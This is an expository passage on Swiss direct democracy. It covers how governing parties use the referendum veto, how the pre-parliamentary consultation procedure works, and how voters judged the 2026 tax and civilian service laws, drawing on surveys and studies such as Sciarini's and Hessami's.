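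The People's Party has opposed its coalition partners more broadly and aggressively than the other governing parties have, although Linder and Mueller report that the Social Democrats oppose the rest of the coalition slightly more often. In 1992 Blocher led the successful campaign against joining the European Economic Area, which would have tied Switzerland closely to the EU's market. The party later regularly opposed the government on Europe, immigration and social policy. The other parties accused it of betraying concordance, and this was a large part of their case for removing Blocher in 2007.

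The bargain seems to be that a governing party helps write laws and accepts most of them, but keeps the right to fight those it dislikes most. Both parties used the veto many times while in government. Their partners can punish a party that goes too far, as they did in 2007. Linder and Mueller add an argument from game theory, that parties which must deal with one another repeatedly have reason to keep their agreements, because today's opponent may be tomorrow's ally. But this works only if alliances change from one subject to the next, since a party that always loses to the same majority has little to lose by calling a referendum.

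Some disputes also allow no compromise. In 1977 the Federal Council proposed daylight saving time, and farmers objected that their cows would give less milk. Moving the clocks by half an hour would have satisfied nobody. The farmers called a referendum and won, even though the People's Party, which grew out of the old farmers' party, was in the government. Parliament passed a new bill two years later, and the farmers let it stand.

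Governing parties have also begun to bypass the coalition by launching popular initiatives. Bochsler, Hänggli and Häusermann report in *Consensus Lost?* (2015) that these parties never launched more than three in a decade before 1990, but launched nine in the period after 2000. An initiative doesn't veto a law, but it lets a party campaign on a subject of its choice. Bochsler and colleagues cite later work by Leemann, which attributes the growing use of initiatives largely to electoral competition and to signature requirements that have become easier to meet as the electorate has grown. Bochsler and colleagues conclude that parties, including those in government, increasingly use direct democracy to compete in elections. Leemann's earlier study found no systematic evidence of this motive, but it covered referendums against laws, not initiatives.

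### Polarisation and the fight over seats

Polarisation, the growing distance between parties, has put this arrangement under strain. Bochsler and colleagues used a 2014 survey in which experts placed Europe's parties on economic and cultural scales, and found the Swiss party system among the most polarised on both. Unusually, the largest Swiss parties were also the furthest apart. By Freiburghaus and Mueller's count, the parties at the two ends of the spectrum have together held more than half the seats in the National Council since 1991. The four governing parties agree in fewer and fewer votes. The two chambers have also found it harder to settle their differences. They needed seven conciliation committees, which try to end deadlocks between them, in 1991–1995, and more than twenty in every four-year term since 2007.

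Freiburghaus and Mueller describe a vicious circle in which polarised parties use popular votes to mobilise their supporters, which puts still more divisive questions on the agenda. A compromise can then lose because the left thinks it does too little and the right too much. Even so, a study of about 8,000 National Council decisions from 1995 to 2004, which Linder and Mueller discuss, found that the council rarely ended in deadlock and that the centre parties won most often. The People's Party's hard line had won it voters but reduced its influence in the chamber. Polarisation may have helped voters in one respect, since research that Bochsler and colleagues review found that it brought parties' positions closer to those of their own supporters, especially on cultural questions.

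In January 2022 Freiburghaus and Mueller surveyed 83 Swiss political scientists about possible reforms. Among those who wanted to address polarisation, some would have excluded the People's Party from government, and others would have given the government a broader base. If the co-optation argument is right, exclusion would be risky, because the country's largest party would have every reason to challenge whatever the other parties agreed on. The People's Party's one year in opposition, in 2008, was too short to test this.

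The current dispute concerns the two seats of the FDP, as the Radicals now call themselves. The Centre, the successor to the Christian Democrats, has one seat and wants to take a second from the FDP. Blick's *Mitte versus FDP*, published after the Centre's Martin Pfister joined the government in 2025, predicted that the decisive fight would come at the end of 2027, when the newly elected parliament chooses the whole Federal Council. With the Social Democrats, Greens and Green Liberals, the Centre would have 134 votes in the present parliament, ten more than it needs. The People's Party also has a claim to a third seat, having polled 30.4% in autumn 2025, but its campaign director said it would not seek one, according to Swissinfo's *The Swiss People's Party is not coveting a third seat in government*.

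A vacancy in 2026 showed that the parties still hold firmly to the formula. When Guy Parmelin of the People's Party resigned, his party nominated two hardliners, Thomas Aeschi and Michael Graber, for the election on 9 December. According to Blick's *SVP-Bundesratsticket*, Graber first became widely known by leading the campaign against a federal climate protection law. Fighting one of the government's laws in a referendum thus did not stop his party from nominating him. Politicians in the Centre and the FDP complained about both men, partly over a scuffle with federal police in 2024, and the Greens nominated their own candidate. But the Centre accepted that the seat belonged to the People's Party, according to Blick's *So kann die Mitte das SVP-Ticket beim Bundesrat sprengen*, and the FDP's parliamentary leaders recommended voting for one of the party's two nominees.

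The FDP had a practical reason for caution, since it will need the People's Party's votes to defend its own second seat. Blick's account of this bargaining hardly mentions the threat of referendums and focuses on votes in parliament and the 2027 elections. The Greens' position also suggests that the threat no longer wins a party a seat in government. They helped to force the arms-export vote and want to join the government, but remain outside it.

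## Consultation before a Swiss bill reaches parliament

Parties outside the government, and associations that do not stand for election, can influence a Swiss bill before parliament sees it. Preparing the bill is the longest part of law-making. Federal decisions between 1995 and 1999 took an average of 51 months, including 35 for preparation and 12 in parliament (Sciarini 2022, *Le processus législatif*).

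### From first draft to message

An official, a working group or an outside expert usually writes the first draft. At this point the department in charge may informally consult a few important organisations, a step the Swiss call pre-consultation. It may also appoint an expert committee to examine the draft or to work out what it should contain. According to Linder and Mueller, the government looks for members who know the subject and represent the groups the law would affect, so that their disagreements come out early.

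Germann and colleagues, whose work Sciarini summarises, studied the committee system near its peak around 1980, when there were 373 committees. Organisations able to force a referendum held fewer than a fifth of the seats, while officials and academics held just over half. Members rarely mentioned the referendum openly, although it influenced the negotiations. These figures include many committees that drafted no laws, so the organisations may have been stronger on the committees that did.

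Departments now use expert committees much less than in the 1970s. According to Sciarini, 37% of measures that were open to a popular vote or began as popular initiatives went through an expert committee between 1971 and 1976, compared with 8% between 2011 and 2015. The administration has more experts of its own, and polarisation has probably made it harder for committees to agree on a compromise.

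Use of the consultation procedure, by contrast, rose from 39% of these measures to 53% over the same period. The department publishes the draft with an explanation and asks for written opinions. The Swiss Federal Assembly's *Federal Act on the Consultation Procedure* (2005) requires consultation for constitutional amendments, federal acts, the more important treaties, and ordinances of major significance. The government must invite replies from the cantons, the parties in parliament, the national associations of communes, cities and mountain regions, the main business and labour federations, and any other groups with a particular interest in the draft. Anyone else, including individuals, may also reply.

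Respondents have at least three months to reply, plus three weeks if the period includes the summer holidays, two for Christmas and one for Easter. The authority can shorten the period if the project is urgent, but it must explain why. It can skip the consultation for matters internal to the federal authorities, for urgent laws, or when it already knows what the interested groups think. The last exception leaves some room for judgement, though the authority must justify using it.

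The department must consider the replies, summarise them in a report and publish both. It doesn't have to follow any of the replies. Linder and Mueller write that officials try to keep the parts of a draft that have enough support and to avoid leaving any participant worse off than before. Other federal offices and departments then comment on the revised draft. Finally, the Federal Council adopts it and sends it to parliament with a "message" that explains the bill's purpose, history and costs.

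Parliamentary committees can also write bills, and they run their own consultations on them. A quarter of the federal laws passed between 2007 and 2023 began as committee bills, according to the Parlamentsdienste's *Faktenblatt Gesetzgebung* (2025).

The 2005 Act originally let departments hold a less formal "hearing" on minor projects. The Parlamentarische Verwaltungskontrolle (2011), which evaluates the administration for parliament, reported that participants complained about short deadlines and about how officials chose whom to invite and weighed the replies. The Federal Council then proposed to abolish the separate hearing, set firmer rules on deadlines and report the results more openly. Parliament amended the Act in 2014. The current text has no separate hearing and requires a report on the results, but it still sets no rule for how officials should weigh one reply against another.

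### How a reply carries a threat

Suppose a draft law raises the retirement age by a year and adds a supplement for people on low pensions. A trade union federation replies that it could accept the higher age if the supplement were doubled, but would otherwise collect signatures for a referendum. Officials know that the federation can get the 50,000 signatures, so they have to judge whether voters would side with it. They also have to consider the employers, who might accept the original supplement but call for a referendum against a doubled one.

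Neidhart's thesis that law-making is negotiation depends on this kind of exchange. Political scientists say an organisation has "referendum capacity" if others believe it could force a vote.

A Swiss association can force a popular vote on a bill that parliament has passed, so officials have a reason to satisfy it even if they find its arguments weak and no member of parliament agrees with it. Ordinary lobbyists can offer information or political support, or threaten trouble at the next election, but a government with a secure majority can still pass its bill over their objections.

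The same consultation procedure covers ordinances, which voters cannot challenge in a referendum. Christe and colleagues, cited by Sciarini, counted 946 consultations between 2006 and 2014, 53% of them on ordinances. An association can object to an ordinance as it would to a law, but it has no referendum to threaten if officials ignore it. Comparing how much officials revise draft laws and draft ordinances would be a useful test of Neidhart's thesis, although the comparison would have to allow for ordinances being more technical.

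The many consultations on ordinances also show that avoiding referendums cannot be the only reason to consult. Officials want to find technical mistakes and learn whether a rule will work in practice. Sciarini thinks the cantons are invited mainly because they will have to carry out the law, and only secondarily because they could help force a vote.

A group's promise not to seek a referendum is not binding. Its members may disagree with the leaders who wrote the consultation reply, and anyone outside the group can still collect signatures.

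### The energy law of 2017

The energy law that voters accepted in 2017 shows what concessions can and cannot achieve. After the Fukushima nuclear accident of March 2011, the government decided that Switzerland should not replace its nuclear power stations when they closed. It put a draft law out for consultation from September 2012 to January 2013 and sent parliament a bill in September 2013. Parliament passed the law three years later, on 30 September 2016.

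The final law kept the core of the consulted draft. It banned new nuclear power stations but set no closing date for existing ones, and it funded more renewable electricity through a surcharge on power bills. Parliament changed other parts considerably. It dropped a requirement that electricity suppliers meet energy-saving targets, set end dates for the main subsidies, and added temporary payments for existing large hydropower plants that were selling electricity below cost.

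These changes made the law easier for business and the mountain cantons to accept. The FDP was divided, but its delegates narrowly recommended a Yes. The People's Party collected signatures anyway. It objected to the cost of the whole policy and expected it to increase dependence on imported electricity, so shorter subsidies were unlikely to satisfy it. On 21 May 2017, 58.2% voted for the law.

The concessions probably helped to win that vote, since a united right would have been much harder to beat. But they may have had causes other than the threat of a referendum. Electricity prices had fallen while the bill was in preparation, which gave hydropower companies a strong case for help, and the right gained seats in the 2015 election while parliament was still debating the bill. The same parliament might have made many of these changes even if nobody could have forced a vote.

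### Do consultations change bills?

*Die Berücksichtigung von Stellungnahmen zu Vernehmlassungen durch Bundesrat und Parlament* (Sägesser 2007) examined how the government and parliament treated requests from the organisations that are always invited to reply. It covered 14 federal laws passed between January 2006 and spring 2007, and concluded that consultation had considerable influence.

Sciarini (2011) was more sceptical in *Les effets de la consultation sur les processus de décision*. In six of the 14 laws, the changes made after consultation were minor. All 14 were new or completely revised laws, which respondents probably have more room to change than a small amendment. Sägesser also did not compare them with laws that skipped consultation. An organisation that could not reply formally might have won the same change through its allies in parliament.

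Sciarini used data on bills from the 1995–1999 legislature to test whether consultation settles disputes. If it does, a bill that has gone through it should meet less opposition later than a similar bill that has not. He measured conflict in parliament by the votes in both chambers and by how often a bill went back and forth between them. Bills that had gone through a consultation or an expert committee met no less conflict, and opponents were just as likely to force a referendum on them.

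In some cases consultation even seemed to increase conflict. Sciarini's explanation is that a formal reply makes parties and associations reveal their positions, which they then defend in parliament. Only pre-consultation, the early and informal contact with a few organisations, sometimes reduced conflict, but it is highly selective and the public cannot see it. Sciarini treats the apparent trade-off between openness and compromise as a hypothesis rather than a result.

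These findings count against the idea that sending out a draft for comment is enough to prevent a referendum. They are weaker evidence against the broader idea that the threat of a referendum shapes bills in advance. Departments consult most on important and divisive bills, and although Sciarini allowed for how contentious a bill was at the start, this is hard to measure. If consultation halved the risk of a referendum for bills that began with twice the usual risk, those bills would still face referendums as often as the others. Officials may also have softened a bill before writing the first draft, so a bill with no formal consultation could still reflect the threat.

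According to the Parlamentsdienste, opponents forced votes on 34 of the 479 laws that the government had drafted (7.1%) and 11 of the 160 that parliament had drafted (6.9%) between 2007 and 2023. Parliament's bills skip some of the government's preparatory stages, but this does not seem to have made them more likely to be challenged. Because these bills still go through consultation, the comparison is better evidence about the other preparatory work than about consultation. It is also rough, since the two groups of laws may differ in subject and importance.

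Sciarini estimated that consultation lengthened the whole legislative process by 26 months, after allowing for other factors, even though respondents normally have only three months to reply. Most of the delay came from preparing the documents, analysing the replies and agreeing on a revised text within the administration. The delay itself benefits opponents who prefer the current law.

### Who takes part

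Christe and colleagues recorded every interest group that replied to any of 296 consultations between 2008 and 2011. The median consultation drew 56 respondents of all kinds, and the largest drew 363. Interest groups made up nearly two thirds of the participants and sent about half of the replies.

Sixty per cent of groups took part in only one consultation and 80% in no more than three, while 1% took part in at least a tenth of all consultations. The most active included the business federation Economiesuisse, the small-business association and the trade union federation. These organisations have staff who can study a long draft and answer within three months. Their leaders or specialists often write the reply, and ordinary members may not agree with it.

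There is much less evidence on which groups get their way than on which groups take part often. Linder and Mueller expect groups to do best when they defend an immediate benefit for their own members and can withhold something that others need. A large company, for example, can threaten to leave Switzerland if parliament regulates its market. Consumers cannot make a comparable threat and often disagree among themselves. Environmental organisations have more members than the biggest parties, but they campaign for things like clean air, which people enjoy whether or not they help to pay for the campaign.

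### Influence moves to parliament

In the 1970s, people involved in lawmaking thought that most of the important decisions were made before a bill reached parliament. The political scientist Hanspeter Kriesi asked participants in the major decisions of 1971–1976 which stages had mattered most. Sciarini and his colleagues asked the same question about the eleven most important decisions of 2001–2006. The table gives each stage's share of the answers, from 353 interviews in the first study and 309 in the second.

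| Stage | 1971–1976 (%) | 2001–2006 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 28 | 21 |
| Expert committee | 18 | 8 |
| Consultation procedure | 15 | 7 |
| Separate consultation of the cantons | 0 | 9 |
| Final drafting by the administration | 7 | 2 |
| Federal Council's decision | 10 | 14 |
| Parliamentary committees | 14 | 24 |
| Full chambers | 8 | 15 |

The share for all stages before parliament fell from 78% to 61%, and parliament's rose from 22% to 39%. Sciarini also found that the governing parties had gained influence while business associations and unions had lost it. Parliament mattered most in purely domestic decisions. The administration and its negotiators dominated agreements with the EU, and parliament could change little in what they had signed.

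This is partly because parliament reorganised itself. Until 1991 it mostly set up a new committee for each bill. Since then each chamber has had about a dozen permanent committees, whose members work on the same subjects for years and can challenge the administration's experts. The National Council followed the majority of its committee in 87% of votes between 1996 and 2018. Mach, Varone and Eichenberger also describe a profound change in the associations' strategies since the early 1990s, as negotiation between the state and a few large federations gave way to more open competition among groups.

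In the studies that Sciarini reviews, parliament amended about 40% of bills in both the 1970s and the 2010s, although Linder and Mueller write that it now changes the government's bills much more than it used to. The number of amended bills rose because parliament handled more of them. Gava and colleagues used a computer to compare 1,672 texts as they entered and left parliament between 1999 and 2015, and found changes in 38%. Parliament concentrated on important bills and those that attracted media attention, which may explain why people who worked on major laws noticed a shift that does not appear in the overall rate.

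Gava and colleagues also found that parliament was more likely to amend bills that had gone through more elaborate preparation. This fits badly with the older view that parliament approved whatever the associations had agreed. However, the study did not measure how divisive each bill was at the start, and divisive bills may simply get both more preparation and more amendments.

This does not mean that the referendum threat has weakened. Members of parliament can anticipate a referendum as well as officials can, and they know from the consultation which groups objected to which clauses. In the energy law, parliament itself made the main concessions to the right. Some of the negotiation has moved to parliament, where elected politicians take part and the final debates are public, although the committees still meet in private.

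### Whether the veto serves voters or organisations

The Constitution gives the referendum to voters, but the leaders of organisations are its main users while a law is being prepared. Linder and Mueller cite the constitutional lawyer Huber, who complained that Swiss laws had become the product of negotiations between unelected interest groups. They think this complaint was fairer when parliament was weak, but accept that well-organised groups still have an advantage.

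Defenders of the system can answer, in line with Moser's model, that a referendum threat is only as strong as the voter support behind it, since an association cannot make a majority vote No. On this view, the associations warn the authorities which bills voters would reject.

Organisations that threaten a referendum get their bargaining power from voters' opposition to a bill, but they can use it to win concessions that don't address that opposition. Suppose voters would reject a bill because it raises electricity prices, and a farmers' association is the only group ready to collect signatures. The government exempts farms from the increase, so the association drops its campaign, and everybody else still pays the higher price.

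Linder and Mueller make a related distinction between compromises that burden the people who negotiated them and compromises that shift the burden to others. If workers get an extra week of holiday in exchange for longer hours, they bear the burden themselves. If lower benefits for future employees fund the holiday, the burden falls on people who had no part in the agreement.

A group can also have bargaining power even if it would lose the vote, because a referendum delays a law and costs the law's supporters money, as the arms-export vote of 2026 did. A government in a hurry may prefer to make a small concession. If Ursprung is right about propaganda, a group with money can also win over some of the voters it needs.

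The best protection against such deals is that no organisation controls the veto. If the government satisfies the farmers and leaves everyone else with the higher price, a consumer group or a rival party can still collect signatures against the law. Linder and Mueller see this as a last resort for weaker interests, which in other countries may have none. In 1969, students at the Federal Institute of Technology in Zurich called a referendum against a new law on their university and won. It helped that the law affected them directly and that they were easy to bring together. Electricity customers who would each lose a few francs a month have much less reason to organise a signature drive.

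## How Swiss voters judge complex bills

Organised groups mostly decide which Swiss laws go to a popular vote, but the outcome depends on voters with no special knowledge of the subject. The average number of federal votes has also risen, from 2.2 a year between 1874 and 1970 to 8.5 a year since (Schaub and Bühlmann 2022, *Direkte Demokratie in der Schweiz*). The official booklet for the five votes of June 2021 ran to more than 140 pages, including 40 for the 87 articles of a single climate law.

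### Knowledge and shortcuts

A voter chooses competently when she votes as she would if she knew what the bill would do. She can do this by reading about the bill or by using a shortcut, such as the advice of a party that usually shares her views. A good shortcut leads to the right vote without any knowledge of the bill, so a survey finding that voters know little doesn't show that they vote badly.

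A shortcut such as following a party's advice works only if the source understands the bill and wants what the voter wants on that subject. In 2026, for example, the Social Democrats recommended taxing spouses separately, a reform under which couples with one income may pay more. A married man whose wife has no paid job and who follows that advice votes as he would have chosen to himself only if he cares more about equality than about his tax bill.

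Political scientists call it "systematic" reasoning when voters judge a bill by its content and the arguments about it. In "heuristic" reasoning, voters rely on cues such as party advice or trust in the government, which suggest how to vote without explaining the bill. Most people probably do some of both.

Studies disagree about how much Swiss voters know, partly because researchers set different standards. In Schaub and Bühlmann's summary, Gruner and Hertig found them rather ignorant in 1983, and Bütschi found them rather competent ten years later. In work published in 2005, Hanspeter Kriesi found that voters had little awareness of the problems they were voting on. But he argued that people who start out knowing little can still choose sensibly by using the arguments and cues that competing parties and campaigns supply. On that view, the quality of a decision depends as much on the campaign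 as on the voters.

### What voters read and hear

Since 1978 the government has had to send every voter an official booklet before each federal vote. Hessami (2016) explains in *How do voters react to complex choices in a direct democracy?* that the Federal Chancellery must keep the booklet short, objective and transparent, and may not use it to steer voters towards a Yes. But the booklet appears in the Federal Council's name and includes the recommendation of parliament, which passed the law in dispute.

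The Bundeskanzlei's *Volksabstimmung 14. Juni 2026* (2026) is a typical example. It covers one popular initiative and one law, a reform of civilian service. The law gets a two-page summary, six pages of detail, four pages of arguments and then the legal text, so readers can choose how much detail to read. The editorial deadline was 13 March, three months before the vote, so it could not cover anything that came up later in the campaign.

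In gfs.bern's *Analyse VOX Mars 2026* (2026), a survey of 3,271 people that the polling institute carried out for the Chancellery, 89% of voters reported using the booklet. About 79% used newspaper articles, 71% television programmes and 35% social media. Three months later, 85% reported using the booklet and 42% social media, according to gfs.bern's *Analyse VOX Juin 2026* (2026). These figures are self-reported and don't distinguish voters who glanced at the summary from those who read the legal text.

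Other sources depend on what journalists and campaigners find interesting. *Abstimmungsmonitor Juni 2026* (2026), fög's study of media coverage before the June 2026 vote, found very heavy coverage of the initiative that would have capped the Swiss population at ten million, but little coverage of the civilian service law. Voters therefore got less help from the news on the item they were probably less familiar with.

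### Two laws of 2026

In March 2026, 54.3% of voters accepted a law on individual taxation. Switzerland had taxed married couples on their combined income, which often pushed them into a higher tax bracket. Couples with two similar incomes tended to pay more than if they were unmarried, and couples with one main income tended to pay less. Under the reform, everyone files a separate return. Parliament had passed it by 101 votes to 93 in the lower house and 22 to 21 in the upper house. Ten cantons demanded a vote, and so did an alliance that included the Centre, the People's Party and the farmers' union.

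The reform of civilian service passed in June with 52.5% of the vote. Men who object to military service on grounds of conscience can do civilian service instead, but it lasts one and a half times as long as the military service they have left. A soldier who had nearly finished could therefore switch and serve only a few more days. The reform set a minimum of 150 days and tightened the rules on planning assignments. The left and the Green Liberals opposed it.

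The tax law was rather hard to understand for 22% of voters, and the civilian service law for 20%. The table compares the parties' recommendations with how their supporters voted, according to gfs.bern's two surveys.

| Party supported | Advice on taxation | Supporters voting Yes (%) | Advice on civilian service | Supporters voting Yes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's Party | No | 30 | Yes | 81 |
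| Centre | No | 36 | Yes | 64 |
| FDP | Yes | 54 | Yes | 71 |
| Green Liberals | Yes | 69 | No | 36 |
| Social Democrats | Yes | 87 | No | 17 |
| Greens | Yes | 94 | No | 9 |
| None | – | 57 | – | 51 |

In all twelve cases, most of a party's supporters voted as the party advised. Voters following party cues would produce this pattern, but so would voters who studied the bill and judged it by values they share with their party. The FDP's result on taxation suggests that advice alone doesn't determine how supporters vote. The party's women's section had launched the initiative that led to the law, and the party recommended a Yes, yet 46% of the party's supporters voted No. Similarly, in November 2025 only a narrow majority of Social Democratic supporters backed an inheritance tax initiative from the party's youth wing (gfs.bern, 2026).

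Trust in the Federal Council, which recommended both laws, was even less closely related to how people voted. On civilian service, the Yes share was 52% or 53% at every level of trust. On taxation, the Yes share was lower among people with little trust (41%), but among everyone else it did not rise steadily with trust.

The surveys also asked people to explain their vote in their own words. On taxation, 18% of Yes voters mentioned equality between men and women, 15% fairer taxes and 11% the extra tax on married couples. Among No voters, 26% mentioned more work for the tax authorities and 17% the disadvantage for traditional families. Both objections match the law's effects, since it creates millions of additional tax returns and tends to raise taxes for one-income couples. Hardly anyone said they had followed a recommendation. About a fifth on each side gave no reason.

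The reasons people give after a vote are imperfect evidence of how they decided. A voter who followed her party may offer an argument from its leaflets as her reason, perhaps without realising that the party's advice came first. But someone who can name a relevant effect of the law has at least learned something about it, whether before or after deciding.

Voters explained their civilian service vote in less detail. Among Yes voters, 36% gave no reason, compared with 13% of No voters. The most common reasons for voting Yes were to strengthen national defence (13%), to strengthen the army and civil protection (12%) and to maintain the army's numbers (11%). Only 3% mentioned soldiers who switch to civilian service late, the problem that the 150-day minimum was supposed to solve. Among No voters, 31% said they supported civilian service, which the law did not abolish. Many people in both camps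 seem to have voted on whether they cared more about the army or about civilian service.

This is also a shortcut, because it treats a bill's stated purpose as a guide to its effects. It works if the bill would achieve its purpose, but the two sides disagreed about whether this one would. Among No voters, 52% agreed that the army's numbers must be secured in the long term, but 80% thought that stricter rules would weaken civilian service without strengthening the army, compared with only 20% of Yes voters.

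gfs.bern concludes that concern for the army's numbers decided the vote, because that argument won support beyond the Yes camp. Its report also suggests that an argument mattered more the further apart the two camps were on it. By that standard, the dispute over whether the reform would work mattered more, with a gap of 60 points compared with 37. The voters who were least certain were also those asked about the mechanism. On whether the army needs enough people, 9% had no opinion, but on whether the 150-day minimum would prove a genuine conflict of conscience and discourage late switching, 17% had none.

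### Bills with many parts

A law that makes many changes is harder to judge than one that makes a single change. Hessami tested how this affects results in 153 federal votes from 1978 to 2010, of which 67 were mandatory referendums and 86 were optional ones. She left out popular initiatives.

To measure complexity, she read the part of each official booklet that explains the proposal and counted the separate subjects, using signs such as bullet points, subheadings and words like "first" and "second". The introduction of a motorway toll in 1984 counted as one subject. A health insurance reform of 1987 had twelve, including unlimited cover for hospital stays and a daily allowance for mothers, and only 28.7% voted for it. The proposals averaged just under four subjects. Others can check the counts, but the method gives a far-reaching change the same weight as a trivial one and doesn't measure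 how hard each subject is.

She then compared proposals that went to a vote on the same day, allowing for the policy area and for the positions of the National Council, business associations and unions. For optional referendums, with N as the number of subjects, her estimate of the part of the Yes share that depends on complexity is

5.872 × N − 0.416 × N²

in percentage points. This rises until N is about 7 and then falls. A law with seven subjects would get about 15 points more than a law with one, other things being equal, and a law with twelve would get about 10 points less than the law with seven. Even the law with twelve subjects would therefore do about 5 points better than the simplest one. The results fit the idea that voters punish very complicated laws, but they don't show that simple laws are the safest.

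The downward part of the curve is less certain, because only 14 of the optional referendums had more than seven subjects. For mandatory referendums, the bend was not statistically significant. The estimates also look unstable, because in the simpler model for optional referendums, support in the National Council goes with a clearly higher Yes share, but that relationship disappears when Hessami allows for the curve. Politicians choose what to put in a bill and opponents choose which laws to challenge, so complicated laws may differ from simple ones in ways that the controls miss. Hessami thinks this makes her estimates conservative, since politicians who choose the best number of subjects for each bill would hide the relationship.

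She explains the rise by arguing that each additional subject can win over another group. A government might, for example, offset a higher retirement age with better pensions for low earners. The survey data partly support this. In optional referendums on laws with up to seven subjects, Yes voters had more varied political views when a law had more subjects, but they were no more varied in age, education or occupation.

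Her explanation for the fall draws on Eichenberger and Serna's argument about mistakes. Suppose a law benefits 70% of voters and harms 30%, and everyone votes according to their own interest. If nobody makes a mistake, 70% vote Yes. But if the law is so complicated that one voter in five misjudges whether it benefits or harms them, 56% of the electorate correctly vote Yes and another 6% do so by mistake, for a total of 62%. Both groups are equally likely to make mistakes, but the law loses support because the group that benefits is larger.

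Hessami assumes that most Swiss laws benefit the average voter. But if a law harmed 70% of voters, and 20% of voters on each side mistakenly voted against their own interests, its support would rise from 30% to 38%. Random mistakes push any result towards an even split, so confusion among voters can help a harmful law survive a referendum as well as help defeat a beneficial one.

### Do confused voters vote No or stay at home?

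In the second half of her study, Hessami used surveys taken after votes between 1981 and 2010, which asked people whether they had found it easy or difficult to work out how a proposal would affect them personally. In 39% of the almost 43,000 answers about optional referendums, people said it had been rather difficult.

People reported more difficulty when a law covered more subjects, but the increase was smaller for those with more education. People who reported difficulty were more likely to abstain and, if they voted, more likely to vote No. These relationships held after Hessami allowed for education, interest in politics, knowledge of the proposal and how important people thought it was.

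Confused voters who stay at home change the balance between Yes and No only if they would have leaned one way, but those who vote No because they are unsure make a law more likely to fail. Their No may be the kind of mistake Eichenberger and Serna describe, or it may be deliberate caution, since rejecting a law keeps rules that people already know. Votes on unpopular laws would help to separate the two explanations, because random mistakes should make confused voters more favourable to such laws than other voters are, while caution should make them less favourable. Hessami does not report this comparison.

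The direction of causation is also uncertain, because someone who dislikes a law may afterwards call it hard to assess. The question also covers only personal consequences. In the 2026 tax vote, only 6% of Yes voters mentioned being affected as a married person, and 3% mentioned saving money. Many people may therefore know why they want a law even if they cannot calculate their own gain or loss.

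The recent surveys give some idea of how often people abstain because they don't understand the issues. In March 2026, 12% of non-voters said they had been unable to decide and 8% said the subjects were too complicated. In June the figures were 16% and 7%. More people said they had forgotten, or that something had prevented them from voting. Turnout was particularly low among people who support no party, at 27% in March and 35% in June. They have no party to advise them, but they are probably also less interested in politics.

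gfs.bern reports that unclear points about equality, together with fears about cost, added to the opposition to one popular initiative in the November 2025 votes. However, voters may be more cautious about an initiative than about a law that parliament has passed.

### Several votes on one day

Swiss voters usually decide several questions on the same day. Earlier research that Hessami reviews found that people are less aware of each question when there are several, and find it harder to vote in line with their preferences. Bowler and colleagues found lower turnout and a greater tendency to vote No on ballots with many questions. Stadelmann and Torgler found that voters relied more on parliament's recommendation.

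Voters who haven't studied a law passed by parliament may reject it, or they may follow parliament's recommendation and vote Yes. These opposite effects may be why the number of questions made no clear difference to the Yes share in Hessami's own data, which included days with up to nine questions. But the Yes share can stay the same on average even when voters give each question less thought.

One ballot question can also affect another by changing who votes. In June 2021 voters unexpectedly rejected the 87-article climate law. Schaub and Bühlmann report that many commentators attributed this to two initiatives on pesticides and drinking water held the same day, which drew out rural voters, who were less favourable to the climate law. If the commentators were right, the government can improve a law's chances by choosing what else goes on the ballot.

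The population initiative of June 2026 probably brought many people to the civilian service vote. On average, voters rated the importance of the initiative at 8.1 out of 10 and that of the civilian service law at 6.4. But turnout was almost the same, at 58.9% and 58.3%, so nearly everyone who came for the initiative also voted on the law.

### Campaigns and money

For each of the two laws of 2026, 61% of voters said they had known from the start how they would vote. Another 30% decided during the campaign, and the rest at the last moment. Both laws passed by less than ten points, so voters who decided later could have changed either result.

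Polls showed some loss of support for the taxation law during the campaign. *1. Welle der "SRG Trendumfragen" zur Volksabstimmung vom 8. März 2026* (Golder and Mousson, 2026) found a majority for the law at the start of the campaign. By mid-February, gfs.bern's *2nd SRG trend survey on the federal vote of 8 March 2026* (2026) found only a narrow one. Some early supporters may have learned that the law would cost them money, or that their party opposed it. Others may have believed misleading claims. The fall in support does not show which of these happened, although only the last would make the vote less competent.

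The effect of money is even harder to measure. The side with the larger budget may also have the support of the government and most of parliament, and donors tend to give most when they expect a close result, so comparing budgets with results can overstate or understate the effect of spending. Campaigners declared 15.5 million francs for and against the population initiative, more than for any other initiative since disclosure became compulsory. Its subject was familiar, and 73% of voters had decided from the start. The same money would probably have more effect in a vote on an obscure law, because fewer people would have a settled opinion.

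Campaigners can spend money on explaining a law and telling voters which groups support it, which helps both people who reason from arguments and those who rely on cues. But Eichenberger and Serna point out that opponents of a popular law can gain from "dirty information" that confuses people. They don't need to persuade voters of anything in particular, because mistakes in both directions by confused voters will bring the result closer to an even split. Supporters of an unpopular law could use the same tactic.

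### When no trusted source objects

Both laws of 2026 divided the parties, so most voters could find a party they trusted on the side they would have chosen with full knowledge. If the government and every large party supported a bill that most voters would reject with full knowledge, party cues would all point to Yes. Voters' mistakes would then favor the bill in every party, and it could pass with a large majority.

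The Swiss procedure offers voters some protection. Somebody has to demand the vote, so a bill almost always has an organised opponent, and the official booklet includes the opponents' arguments. In 1969 the students who forced a vote on the law governing their university warned voters about it themselves.

Voters must also be willing to listen to the opponent. The Group for a Switzerland without an Army opposed the civilian service reform. In gfs.bern's survey, about seven in ten of the voters who rated the group had little trust in it, and 69% of those with little trust voted Yes. Most of them would probably have voted Yes anyway, because they want a strong army. But if a group like this were a bill's only opponent, many people might take its opposition as a reason to vote Yes, even if its warning were correct.

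However, agreement among politicians raises a law's support only modestly. In Hessami's results for all 153 votes, a law backed by 100% of the National Council would get about 10 points more than one backed by 60%, other things being equal. Part of that gain may arise because parliament tends to agree on bills that the public already likes. Voters can therefore reject what the elite agrees on, but it is unclear from Hessami's figures whether they do so because they have understood the bill or because they distrust the people who recommend it.

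General distrust protects voters less well than a specific warning. Voters who reject everything the parties agree on will stop useful bills as well as harmful ones, as Giovanoli thought they did when they refused minor spending in 1884. Cues are therefore enough only if someone voters trust has the knowledge and a reason to object. Otherwise voters have to judge the content themselves, and on the civilian service reform a sixth of them had no opinion on the main provision even after the campaign.

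Cues also matter before any vote. If no organisation notices a harmful clause in time, the law takes effect without a vote.

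## Urgent laws and emergency powers that avoid the Swiss veto

Even well-organised opponents cannot hold back a measure that is already in force or never goes to voters. The Swiss authorities can avoid the ordinary referendum in four ways.

| Measure | Who adopts it | Popular vote |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinance or simple federal decree | Parliament, or in the case of most ordinances the government | None |
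| Urgent federal law lasting more than a year | Parliament | After the law has taken effect |
| Urgent federal law lasting a year or less | Parliament | None |
| Emergency ordinance | Government | None |

### Decisions that never go to voters

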